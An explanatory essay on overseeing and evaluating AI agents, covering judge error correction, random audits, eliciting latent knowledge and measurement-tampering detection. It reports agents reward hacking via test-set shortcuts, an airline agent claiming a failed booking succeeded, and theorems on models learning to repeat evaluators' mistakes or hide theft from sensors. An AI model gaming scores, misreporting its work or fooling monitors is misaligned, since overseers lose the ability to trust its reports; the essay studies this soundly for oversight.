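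Zhang and colleagues used two tests to measure how much their summaries lost. In one, an agent continued a task with the summary in place of its older history. In the other, a model answered questions about earlier conversations.

| Test | Full history | Trained summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Web research (F1 score) | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Repairing software (share solved) | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Questions about past conversations, overall | 0.77 | 0.47 |
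| Questions about the order and timing of events | 0.80 | 0.36 |

The agents did almost as well with the summary, but the score for questions about the past fell by 39%. The tasks and histories were different, so the rows are not directly comparable. One likely reason for the gap is that an agent can reopen a file or repeat a search when the summary lacks something, whereas the model answering questions had only the summary. A supervisor who can't return to the full record has the same limitation as that model. A summary may be good enough for an agent to finish its work but still leave out too much for anyone to reconstruct what it did.

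Some models did better with the summary. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.46 on web research with the summary and 0.38 with its full history, which fits the idea that long records can overwhelm a reader. But on software repair, all four other models that Zhang and colleagues tried, including GPT-6 Luna, did worse with the summary.

They also compared reconstruction with a simpler reward, a judge's direct rating of each summary's quality. Both methods started from the same small model.

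| Summariser | Web research | Repairing software | Questions about the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Trained on a judge's rating | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Trained on reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

Training on the judge's rating helped agents with their tasks but made the summaries less useful for answering questions about the past. Training on reconstruction did better overall, but when a later conversation had changed an earlier fact, it scored only 0.43, compared with 0.71 for training on the judge's rating.

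For oversight, the main weakness of the reconstruction test is that it counts important and trivial facts equally. If a block contains 20 facts, leaving out a deleted backup lowers recall by 0.05, the same as leaving out a folder's name. The test does reward summaries for including facts that are hard to guess, because a model reconstructing the block will probably assume that a routine command worked unless the summary mentions a failure.

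Developers could adapt the test by hiding the blocks they most want a summary to cover, such as failed commands, changes to permissions or departures from the user's instructions. They could also ask questions about these events, as Xu and colleagues did with the reports of coding agents. Either way, someone would first have to find the events in the full record, and a summariser trained on a known list of events might learn to cover little else.

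## Agents judged by their final results

Many evaluations judge only an agent's final product, without even a summary of its steps. Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent for a refund, and the shop's rules require the agent to check that the order is eligible before paying. If one agent runs the check and another skips it, but both refund the right amount and send the same reply, a judge that reads only the request and the reply can't tell the two runs apart.

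In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a test from cases like this. A fixed script handled the requests correctly, and a program then copied the script's runs and made one harmful change to each copy. The test set had 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, with six types of fault. Four of these types, covering 200 runs, left the final reply unchanged.

A judge based on a 14-billion-parameter language model read only the request and the reply. It flagged 34% to 76% of the runs in these four types, although their replies contained no trace of the fault, and it flagged the clean originals just as often. Because the flag rate alone doesn't show whether a judge is detecting faults, Mohammadi subtracts the share of clean originals that a judge flags from the share of their faulty copies that it flags. The difference was zero for all four types.

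When the same model received the full trajectory and an instruction to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. With only 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, about 40% of the judge's flags would be wrong at that rate.

Part of the improvement came from the instruction to the judge. When Mohammadi showed the judge every step but asked only about the reply, the difference was 69 percentage points instead of 100. The step-by-step judge also often missed faults that added an invented promise to the reply. It caught one of the four promises every time but the other three only once in 42 runs. A smaller model with the full trajectory flagged nearly everything, including every clean run.

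### Evidence that only the trajectory contains

Reward hacking means gaining a score without doing the task that the score should measure. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, tested how often agents do this in machine learning work. They asked seven agents to write programs that predict a value from a table of data, and to improve their score on a public test set. Each task contained an optional shortcut that raised the public score but was useless on a second, hidden test set:

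- In the first task, records from the same source, such as one user, appeared in both the training data and the public test. A program could look up that source's earlier values instead of learning to predict new ones.
- In the second, the public test contained near-copies of training records.
- In the third, the labels were coin flips, so no honest method could do better than 50% except by luck.

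Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, received the record of each run, the final program and both scores. On average they classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, and they agreed on 93.6% of the 1,258 runs. In the coin-flip task they agreed on 86.4%, but labels assigned at random at the same rates would have matched about 72% of the time, because both judges considered most of those runs honest. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.52 for this task and 0.872 overall.

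Both judges found reward hacking in 41 of the coin-flip runs, and in all 41 they cited evidence from the trajectory that was not directly visible in the submitted code. Across all three tasks, both judges classified 681 runs as reward hacking, and in 409 of these at least one judge considered the shortcut directly visible in the code.

A final program can score well only because the agent tried many programs and kept the luckiest. In the smallest version of the coin-flip task, which has 20 public test records, a program that guesses has a 13% chance of getting at least 13 right, a score of 65% or more. If an agent tries 20 unrelated guessing programs, the chance that at least one scores that high is 94%. The best of them looks no different from a program that was lucky on the first attempt, and only the trajectory contains the 19 that the agent discarded.

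The judges in this experiment saw the trajectories and the hidden scores, so the results do not show how many cases they would have missed without that information. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* that reviewers who saw only the final submission missed 33 of 505 confirmed hacks.

Judges that agree with each other can also be wrong. Prasad and colleagues had people label 31 runs, and on the 25 where everyone reached a clear verdict, each judge matched the human label 19 times. They had deliberately picked difficult runs, so the judges probably do better on ordinary ones.

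### Failed runs that a judge passes

A judge that reads the whole trajectory can still accept a false claim in the agent's closing message. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an airline agent's booking call returned an error because the payment amounts did not add up. The agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded, and the judge passed the run.

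Quinn and colleagues tried to reduce such mistakes by improving the judge's rubric, the written criteria it follows. A language model read trajectories that the judge had scored wrongly, together with their true outcomes, and revised the rubric. The judge, a small model with 7 billion parameters, did not change. The researchers then tested the original and revised rubrics on new runs from a customer service benchmark and an online shopping benchmark.

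| | Original rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service: failed runs passed | 9 of 52 (17.3%) | 6 of 52 (11.5%) |
| Customer service: successful runs passed | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Shopping: failed runs passed | 23 of 47 (48.9%) | 22 of 47 (46.8%) |

Quinn and colleagues say false passes fell by about half in the customer service result, but the actual reduction is one third. That reduction comes from three runs, including the airline booking, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

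The second row shows a larger problem. With either rubric, the judge rejected eight of the ten successful runs. Its verdicts were right 77.4% of the time with the revised rubric, while a judge that rejected every run would have been right 83.9% of the time, with no false passes. To interpret a pass rate, a developer needs to know how the judge treats successes as well as failures.

### Correcting the pass rate

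Developers commonly report the share of outputs that a judge passes as if it were the share that are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains why this figure is biased and applies a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how many people have a disease from a screening test that is sometimes wrong.

Let θ be the true success rate and μ the share of runs that the judge passes. Let s be the share of successes that it passes and t the share of failures that it rejects. The judge passes two groups of runs, the successes it recognises and the failures it misses:

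μ = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − t).

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

μ = θ(s + t − 1) + (1 − t),

and therefore

θ = (μ + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

Suppose a judge passes 95% of successes, rejects 70% of failures and passes 60% of all runs. The true success rate is then (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30/0.65, or 46%.

The denominator is the share of successes that the judge passes minus the share of failures that it passes. Mohammadi measured the same kind of difference between faulty runs and their clean originals. If the denominator is zero, the judge's verdicts contain no information about success and the formula is undefined. If it is small, the formula magnifies errors. For the judge with the revised customer service rubric, it is 0.20 + 0.885 − 1, or about 0.08, so a one-point error in the pass rate would move the estimate by about 12 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge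 Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the corrected rate grows with 1/(s + t − 1)².

The formula also can't help when the judge reports no failures. In that case μ = 1, and the corrected success rate is t/(s + t − 1), which is never below 100%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with commercial agents in which a judge found no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23.

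*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) measures s and t on a set of outputs whose true quality is known. Here s is the share of the known successes that the judge passes, and t is the share of the known failures that it rejects.

These measurements add uncertainty. Suppose a developer fully checks 100 runs, of which 46 succeeded and 54 failed, and the judge scores another 1,000. With the error rates above, the 95% margin of error around the corrected rate is about 12 points either way, mostly because t is estimated from only 54 failures. If the 100 checked runs were a random sample of the same agent's work, the developer could ignore the judge and use their success rate directly, with a margin of about 10 points. The correction is therefore most useful when someone has already collected the checked runs for an earlier agent.

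### A new agent with more convincing failures

Reusing old error rates is risky because a new agent may fail in different ways. Suppose the judge also passes 60% of a new agent's runs, but rejects only half of the failed ones because they look better than the old agent's. With t = 0.50, the true success rate is 0.10/0.45, or 22%.

| Per 100 runs | Earlier agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 46 | 22 |
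| Successes that the judge passes | 44 | 21 |
| Failures that the judge passes | 16 | 39 |
| All runs that the judge passes | 60 | 60 |

A developer who still used t = 0.70 would credit the new agent with 46%, more than twice its true rate.

In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) assume that the judge's chance of passing a run depends only on features of the trajectory and whether the run succeeded, not on which agent produced it. The judge's average error rates can still differ between agents, because the agents produce different mixtures of trajectories.

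Suppose the judge passes 95% of successes of any length, and rejects 80% of short failures but only 40% of long ones. If three quarters of the earlier agent's failures are short, the judge rejects 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 70% of them. If three quarters of the new agent's failures are long, it rejects 50% of them.

Judges may miss a much larger share of successes in long runs than in short ones. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest runs and those that hit a length limit. Ameur and colleagues did not repeat that analysis, and they note that it does not show that length itself caused the drop.

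Their first theorem gives the exact bias that remains, however much data the developer has. If s and t are the old error rates and s* and t* are the new agent's, the corrected success rate is wrong by

[θ(s* − s) + (1 − θ)(t − t*)] / (s + t − 1).

In the example, the bias is (0.78 × 0.20)/0.65, or 24 points, the gap between 22% and 46%. The estimates rank two agents in the wrong order when the worse agent's bias exceeds the better agent's by more than the true difference between them. In a simulation with four agents, the correction was off by as much as 24.5 points and never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts, even though Ameur and colleagues gave it the exact average error rates from the calibration runs.

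Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict does not reliably help. If a single verdict is right 80% of the time on one kind of failure and 40% on another, the majority of three independent verdicts is right 90% and 35% of the time. The gap in accuracy between the two kinds grows from 40 to 55 percentage points, and the bias can grow with it.

### A separate correction for each kind of run

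If the error rates depend on the kind of run, a developer can apply the correction to each kind separately. Suppose the new agent has completed 180 runs:

| | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 55 | 125 |
| Runs that the judge passes | 26 (47.3%) | 82 (65.6%) |
| s and t from checked runs of earlier agents | 0.95 and 0.80 | 0.95 and 0.40 |
| Corrected success rate | 36.4% | 16.0% |
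| Estimated successes | 20 | 20 |

The total is 40 successes in 180 runs, which gives the true rate of 22%. The developer found this rate without checking any of the new agent's runs.

The second theorem of Ameur and colleagues states when this works. Let x stand for the kind of run, and let μ(x), s(x) and t(x) be the pass rate and error rates for that kind. Then

θ = average of [μ(x) + t(x) − 1] / [s(x) + t(x) − 1] over the new agent's runs.

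The proof repeats the earlier derivation within each kind and averages the results. It requires the checked runs to include both successes and failures of every kind that the new agent produces, which is called the support condition. The judge must also pass successes and failures of each kind at different rates, since otherwise a denominator is zero. Finally, the kinds must capture everything about a trajectory that affects the judge's errors and differs between agents. For example, if new failures come with more confident closing messages and the developer has sorted runs only by length, the old error rates are wrong again.

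### What remains when nobody has checked some kinds of run

Now suppose that the earlier agents never produced long runs, so nobody has checked any. The judge passes 65.6% of the new agent's long runs, but it might pass them at that rate whether or not they succeed. The verdicts would then look the same at any true success rate from 0% to 100%.

The developer still knows that about 20 of the short runs succeeded, so the true number of successes lies between 20 and 145, a success rate between 11% and 81%. In general, let ν be the part of the success rate that comes from the covered kinds of run, and ρ the share of runs in the other kinds. Ameur and colleagues prove that the true rate lies between ν and ν + ρ. When the checked runs determine neither error rate for the uncovered kinds, the calibration data and the agent's own verdicts cannot narrow this range.

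In their example, the covered runs contribute 44.5 points and the other 20% of runs could contribute between 0 and 20 points, so the range is 44.5% to 64.5%. The true rate is 52.5%. An estimate that carries over what the developer knows about short runs is 43.1%, which is below the range.

The developer can narrow the range only with information from outside the verdicts. If that information gave good reason to believe that between 10% and 40% of the 125 long runs succeeded, the overall rate would lie between 18% and 39%.

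Covering every kind of run requires many checks when many features matter. Ameur and colleagues simulated a case with four lengths, four families of tasks and three levels of tool use, which makes 48 kinds of run. They counted a kind as covered once it had at least five checked successes and five checked failures. For the other kinds, their estimate used average error rates instead.

| Checked calibration runs | Share of the new agent's runs in covered kinds | Average error of the estimate |
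|---|---|---|
| 600 | 20.9% | 18.8 points |
| 1,200 | 42.1% | 15.8 points |
| 2,400 | 64.3% | 11.9 points |
| 4,800 | 80.5% | 7.7 points |

Fully checking a random 12% of the new agent's own runs reduced the average error to between 1.8 and 2.0 points, regardless of how many calibration runs there were. Ameur and colleagues don't say how many runs this 12% was, so the comparison doesn't show how many checks it saves.

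### Checking a random sample

The random audit works even if the judge's error rates are unknown. The developer first predicts each run's chance of success from the judge's verdict and the features of the trajectory, then randomly selects runs to check, each with a known probability. Each run's score starts as its prediction. If the run is checked, the developer adds the prediction error (the actual result minus the prediction) divided by the probability of checking that run.

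Suppose the judge passed a run and the prediction for it is 0.73, but the run failed, and it had a 10% chance of being checked. Without a check, the run counts as 0.73. With a check, it counts as 0.73 + (0 − 0.73)/0.10 = −6.57. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × (−6.57) = 0, the right value for a failure. For a success, the average is 1. The prediction cancels in both cases, so a poor prediction makes the estimate less precise but not biased.

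The judge still makes the estimate more precise. With the earlier agent's error rates and 1,000 runs, checking 100 runs at random gives a margin of error of about 8 points, compared with 10 without the judge and 12 with the correction formula. The method requires that the developer draws those runs at random, that no run's prediction uses its own check, and that the checks are right.

Checks are more useful on runs whose outcome is harder to predict. The best allocation makes the chance of checking a run proportional to √(m(1 − m)), where m is the run's predicted chance of success. In the example, m is about 0.73 for runs that the judge passes and 0.06 for those it rejects, so the developer should check passed runs about twice as often. The benefit is modest, since checking all runs at the same rate gave a variance only 7.7% above that of the best allocation in simulations by Ameur and colleagues.

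Stopping early is a more serious problem. A developer might recalculate the margin of error after every run and stop as soon as one agent seems clearly better. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 evaluations of up to 3,000 runs each. The usual 95% intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the evaluations, compared with 99.5% for wider intervals designed for repeated checks.

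Several judges can replace checked runs only under a strong assumption. If three judges are each better than chance, and their errors are independent among runs of the same kind with the same true outcome, their pattern of agreement determines the true success rate. But judges built on the same language model are likely to share mistakes. When Ameur and colleagues made simulated judges' errors more dependent, the method's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points. Auditing a random 10% of runs kept it below 1 point.

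The researchers drew their results mostly from simulations and call for tests with real agents and judges. The simulations affect the size of the errors but not the derivations.

### Noisy experiments in place of checked runs

For some work, nobody can establish the true outcome of any decision. For example, an agent might change a website to make visitors stay longer, and an experiment on a sample of visitors gives only uncertain evidence about whether the change worked. In *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026) estimate what share of such decisions were correct, without knowing whether any particular one was. They call this a null-proportion approach because it resembles the problem in statistics of estimating how many of a set of hypotheses are true.

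The method uses e-values instead of checked outcomes. An **e-value** against a claim is a nonnegative number that is at most 1 on average if the claim is true. It is like the payout of a one-dollar bet against the claim. If the claim is true, the bettor can't expect to profit, so a large payout is evidence that the claim is false.

In a simple version of the method, each decision has one e-value, e, against the claim that the decision was correct. The developer scores each decision as 2 − e, or as 0 if that is negative, and averages the scores. For a correct decision, e is at most 1 on average, so the score is at least 1 on average. An incorrect decision never scores below 0. The result is therefore, on average, at least the true share of correct decisions.

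Suppose an agent makes ten changes. Six have an e-value of 5 and count as 0, while four have an e-value of 0.5 and count as 1.5 each. The counts add up to 6, so the upper estimate is 6/10, or 60%. A single estimate can fall below the true share by chance, so Cho and colleagues also construct confidence sets. The same approach gives a lower estimate when it uses e-values against the claim that each decision was wrong. The full method also lets each decision depend on the results of earlier ones and lets the developer stop at any time.

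They tried it on two agents that proposed changes to make NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, run faster. After each change, they timed the old and new code on randomly generated networks that the agents had not seen. The lower estimate of the share of changes that sped up the code by at least 5% was about 15% for Claude Opus 5, and the upper estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 11%. Each model produced only one sequence of changes, so this is not a general comparison of the two.

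Instead of relying on checked runs, the method assumes that every e-value is valid. Someone must be able to run an experiment on each decision, and the calculation must guarantee the average of at most 1. A judge's verdict has no such guarantee, so it can't serve as an e-value. The experiment must also measure what matters. If a change makes the library faster but causes it to occasionally return a wrong answer, timing it more often will only strengthen the evidence that the change was good.

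### Dividing a budget between cheap and careful labels

Developers who can check outcomes have to decide how much to spend on checking. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, where the labels were used to train a classifier that sorts examples into two classes. They assumed that a careful label cost $1 and that a weak label, produced by a much smaller language model, cost 10 cents. They trained Llama 3 8B on the weak labels and then on the careful ones, and compared different ways to spend the same budget.

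| Budget | Best use, averaged over five language tasks |
|---|---|
| Up to $64 | Only weak labels |
| $256 to $512 | A mixture |
| $1,024 or more | Only careful labels |

The weak labels were right often enough to improve the model, and at first ten of them improved it more than one careful label did. After enough weak labels, more of them added little, and careful labels became a better use of money. In a separate comparison on three tasks with a budget of $257, the best mixture had nine weak labels for every careful one. If it used the whole budget, it had about 1,200 weak labels and 135 careful ones, with roughly half the money spent on each kind.

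The thresholds depend on the model and the prices. In a test with GPT-4o mini, ten careful examples were enough for 92% accuracy. Mallen and Belrose could not find a budget small enough to make weak labels worthwhile in that test. They note that, in practice, careful labels for difficult work would cost far more than $1.

Even unreliable labels can work for training a classifier, because a pretrained model may already encode much of what the classifier needs. When estimating a success rate, however, it is never safe to spend the whole labelling budget on cheap labels, because more verdicts from a judge would not remove the bias in its pass rate.

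Cheap verdicts can still make an audit more precise for the same money. For the judge that passes 95% of successes and rejects 70% of failures, the verdicts account for 44% of the variance in success across the earlier agent's runs. Even unlimited free verdicts could therefore replace at most 44% of the checks in a random audit. At Mallen and Belrose's prices, $200 would buy 200 full checks, which would give a margin of error of 6.9 points. The best mixture, about 156 checks and 436 verdicts, would reduce the margin only to 6.6 points. If a verdict cost 1 cent, the margin would fall to 5.6 points. These figures leave out the cost of running the agent.

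Mallen and Belrose also tried using the careful labels on the examples that the partly trained model was least certain about, which raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at the $257 budget. An audit can favour uncertain runs too, but every run must have some chance of being checked, because otherwise nobody would look at the failures that the judge passes with complete confidence.

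## A vault watched by a camera

An audit works only if the auditor can find out what happened in a run. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which people may be unable to do so, because an AI system acts in ways they can't follow. The paper came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to align powerful AI systems with human interests.

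In the thought experiment, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, receives the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. People rate the predicted footage, a reward model learns from their ratings, and the system looks for the plan with the highest score.

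Some plans keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and put a convincing image in front of the camera. Both lead to the same footage, so people give them the same rating, and G_obs is equal even though the true quality of the outcomes is very different.

The predictor has information that people watching the footage lack. To predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, it must somehow take the image into account. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge, and they call the problem of training a model to report it **eliciting latent knowledge** (ELK). If the model reliably reported whether the diamond was still in the vault, people could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

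### Two reporters that agree in training

The proposal is to add a **reporter**, an extra part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People can't label difficult cases reliably, so they train the reporter on easy ones. For example, a weaker AI system could operate the vault with plans that people understand, including some obvious attempts to block the camera. A reporter that answers correctly about these plans might also answer correctly about complicated ones.

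However, two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A **direct translator** converts the predictor's information into human terms. The predictor might record what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the diamond's position and reports which description fits. The learner in the code review example similarly had to express a reviewer's features in terms of its own.

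A **human simulator** uses only the plan and the footage to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. If the footage hides a theft, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe. When people label the easy cases correctly, both reporters give the same answers, so the labels can't distinguish them. If people mislabel some easy cases, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

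Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to collect labels that might separate the two reporters:

- A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what happened. An observer might overlook the software flaw that the operator used, so a reporter that imitates the observer would give wrong answers. But a reporter that checks for every flaw a person could think of would pass, and it could still miss an attack based on physics that people don't know.
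- AI assistants help people understand more of what happens in the vault. But training a predictor may capture useful facts with less computation than it takes to discover and explain them in human terms.
- People adopt whichever model of the world predicts the footage best. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, and people could then no longer tell which answer was right.

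They conclude that better labels are not enough, and that training must favour the direct translator in some other way. They examine several methods for doing this and argue that these also fall short. They reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case where it fails, so their counterexamples show that a method is not guaranteed to work, not that it would fail on a real system.

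### Learnable mistakes

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove theorems about this concern in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the environment as a graph of causally linked variables, including the agent's answer and its training score. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's model of the world. In their example, a football referee who overrules a correct call because he wrongly thinks his linesmen take bribes is honest but not truthful.

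Rewarding correct answers encourages honesty. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent's observations determine the answer and the agent is capable enough, its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones. But developers can only reward answers that an evaluator considers correct.

Let Y be the true answer, H the evaluator's answer, and o what the agent observes. The evaluator makes **learnable mistakes** if, for some question and some training distribution,

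most probable value of H given o ≠ most probable value of Y given o.

Suppose some training plans use an image to hide a theft from the camera. The agent sees the plan, so it is certain that the diamond is gone. If evaluators answer "safe" in 90% of these cases, the agent scores 0.9 on average by answering "safe" and 0.1 by answering "gone", so it can learn to repeat the evaluators' mistakes.

If evaluators answered "safe" in only 40% of these cases, and the agent couldn't tell which, the honest answer, "gone", would still score best, at 0.6. But suppose 40% of the images are sharp and the rest are blurred, and all evaluators answer "safe" for the sharp ones and "gone" for the blurred ones. The agent can recognise the sharp images and score higher by answering "safe" for those alone. So for a yes-or-no question, the agent can learn to repeat evaluators' mistakes when they are wrong more than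 half the time on a kind of case that it can recognise.

Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and reproduces the evaluator's answers. It makes these assumptions:

- The agent gives one answer and scores 1 if it matches the evaluator's, and 0 otherwise.
- The answer affects nothing except the score.
- Some changes in the environment change which policy scores best.
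- The agent is **robustly capable**, meaning that its policy is the best-scoring one under every distribution considered.
- The agent and the developers use the same set of variables, and the agent is not mistaken about what it observes.

The theorem covers almost all environments of this kind, except for some special combinations of probabilities. The proof starts with a case where the evaluator's most probable answer differs from the most probable true one. The agent's score depends only on matching the evaluator, so its best policy is to give the evaluator's answer. Two of the researchers, Richens and Everitt, had already proved that an agent this capable must have an accurate model of its environment. That model gives the true answer a higher probability than the answer the agent gives, so the agent's answer is not honest. The result cited for this last step also requires the observations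 to determine the true answer, as the plan does in the example.

Developers could try to avoid this outcome by training only on cases that people judge correctly. By Theorem 5.2, even if the evaluator never makes a mistake in training, the training method may still produce an agent that imitates the evaluator if the evaluator would make a mistake under some other distribution and the method does not favor one robustly capable agent over another.

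The proof compares two goals, answering correctly and agreeing with the evaluator. Both goals lead to the same answers in training, so an agent that always pursues agreement is as capable there as an honest one. A training method that doesn't favour either agent might select either. Under the other distribution, the two goals require different answers. The installation log has a similar ambiguity, but it concerns the rater's values, whereas here the feedback doesn't determine how the agent will behave in new situations.

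### What falls outside the theorems

Theorem 5.2 shows only that training may produce the wrong agent, so it would hold even if 999 of 1,000 training runs produced an honest one. It relies heavily on the assumption that training is indifferent between solutions, but real training methods find some solutions more easily than others. If translating the predictor's information is simpler than simulating a person, training might tend towards the direct translator.

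Friedl and colleagues also call a method indifferent if, for all the developers know, it could produce either agent. The theorem therefore still applies when a method has a helpful tendency that nobody has demonstrated, although that tendency might lead to an honest agent. Experiments can show how strong such a tendency is in particular models, but not that it will persist in much more capable ones.

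A method could also break the tie by rewarding something other than answers. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one such proposal from the organisation's ELK contest. It considers two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. A human simulator gives the same answers in both, so the proposal is to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening. But a sensitive reporter could still be inaccurate, since swapping the two answers in difficult cases would leave it just as sensitive.

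The most direct response is to read the model's internal states, since two agents can give the same answers in training but compute them differently. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work use such methods for feedback. But access to internal states is not enough, because the human simulator is also part of the predictor's network, so the method has to use those states to favour one reporter over the other. A classifier trained on people's labels could detect whether the diamond looks safe instead of whether it is safe, and the labels for easy cases would not reveal the mistake.

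An evaluator with a view good enough to prevent every mistake, under every distribution, would remove the problem. Friedl and colleagues note that their results also apply to systems that only answer questions, so replacing the agent with such a system would not remove it.

### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's internal activity can reveal that its measurements are misleading. One of its four datasets represents the vault as short Python programs. Each program starts with a list containing an object called Diamond. A protector and a robber then take several actions, and three measurements follow: the greatest shine of any object in the list, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault.

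In one program, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock of the same hardness. The protector has already rewritten the other two measurements, so all three indicate a diamond.

The measurements are always right for 5,000 trusted programs, which use only simple actions. Another 20,000 programs are untrusted. In 40% of these, the diamond is safe and all three measurements are positive, and in 10% the diamond is gone but all three are positive. A rater who knew these shares would estimate an 80% chance that the diamond is safe whenever an untrusted program has three positive measurements. This estimate is calibrated, but it is the same for every such program.

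To tell these programs apart, Roger and colleagues trained a language model with 350 million parameters to predict the measurements. They then trained **probes**, simple classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input. One technique trains a probe to recognise programs with both positive and negative measurements, since such disagreement suggests tampering. The probe may then also recognise tampering that made all three measurements positive.

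Another technique removes the information about whether all three measurements will be positive, then trains a probe on the trusted programs. Without the removal, the probe could learn to predict the measurements instead of the diamond's location, which is a form of the human simulator's mistake.

Each technique's score is how often it ranked a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

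| Dataset | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | Shine, hardness and printed contents | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI system with a profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions | Three probing techniques improved on the baselines but stayed far from perfect |
| Instructions for revising a text | Three properties of the revised text | Two techniques beat the baselines |
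| Programs for given tasks | Whether each test passes | The baselines did better than the new techniques |

On the vault programs, Roger and colleagues write in one place that no technique came close to a model trained on the true answers, and in another that four techniques did. On the stories, a probe trained on trusted examples did worse than chance because a feature that separated real successes from fake ones led it to rate the fake ones as more likely to be real.

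None of the techniques gives a calibrated estimate. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the fake successes and 10% of the real ones. If 50 untrusted vault programs have three positive measurements, and 40 are real successes and 10 are fake, the detector leaves 36 real and 2 fake ones unflagged. A rater could then raise the estimated chance that an unflagged program's success is real from 80% to 95%. But the rater would need to know the detector's error rates, and measuring them would require true answers for some untrusted programs.

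The researchers also created the tampering themselves; no AI system had learned to do it. They consider the vault dataset their least realistic one. A technique that works there might rely on patterns that real tampering lacks.

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* again considers a predictor for several cameras, and looks for a way to distinguish a diamond that remains in the vault from one that only appears to. It describes a related approach, **mechanistic anomaly detection**. The general idea is to flag a case when the model's internal workings differ from those in trusted cases, even if its answer looks normal. Later experiments have tried this mostly on anomalies other than tampered measurements.

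In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many such detectors on models trained to behave unusually in certain contexts. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none worked for every model and task. The researchers conclude that the methods might be useful when the stakes are low, but need improvement before anyone relies on them for important decisions.

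*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports stronger results with a different method. The method measures how far a set of trusted examples accounts for the model's behaviour on a new input, and flags the input if they account for little of it. On language models with backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), it scored at least 0.98 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. It also worked when someone had disguised the internal activity that other detectors rely on.

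A backdoor is probably easier to detect than a tampered camera, because the model behaves differently when the trigger is present. In the vault, an unfamiliar plan might be a theft or a clever way to protect the diamond, and a detector that flags everything unfamiliar would reject both.

### What a second camera adds

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes what an observer can and cannot distinguish. The paper is a single-author preprint, but the two results that matter for the vault have proofs of only a few lines. The first concerns a single observer. Let O(s) be what the observer sees in state s. Any verdict is some function g of what the observer sees, so

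if O(s) = O(s′), then g(O(s)) = g(O(s′)).

Any observer, however clever, must give the same verdict on two states that look identical, whether the observer is a person, a judge or a monitoring program.

The other result is that a group of observers can distinguish two states if at least one member can. A new observer therefore helps only if it can distinguish two states that no existing member can.

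Consider 100 vaults in four possible states, with two cameras in different positions:

| State | Vaults | Camera 1 shows | Camera 2 shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is on its pedestal | 70 | Diamond | Diamond |
| A thief took it and put an image in front of camera 1 | 12 | Diamond | Empty pedestal |
| A thief replaced it with a glass copy | 8 | Diamond | Diamond |
| A thief took it and hid nothing | 10 | Empty pedestal | Empty pedestal |

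With camera 1 alone, 90 of the 100 vaults appear to contain the diamond and 70 actually do, so the calibrated estimate for each of the 90 is 78%. Camera 2 exposes the 12 images. That leaves 78 vaults that look right on both cameras, and the estimate for each of them rises to 90%. The average squared error over all 100 vaults falls from 0.156 to 0.072. Camera 2 would have added no information if it had stood next to camera 1, behind the same image.

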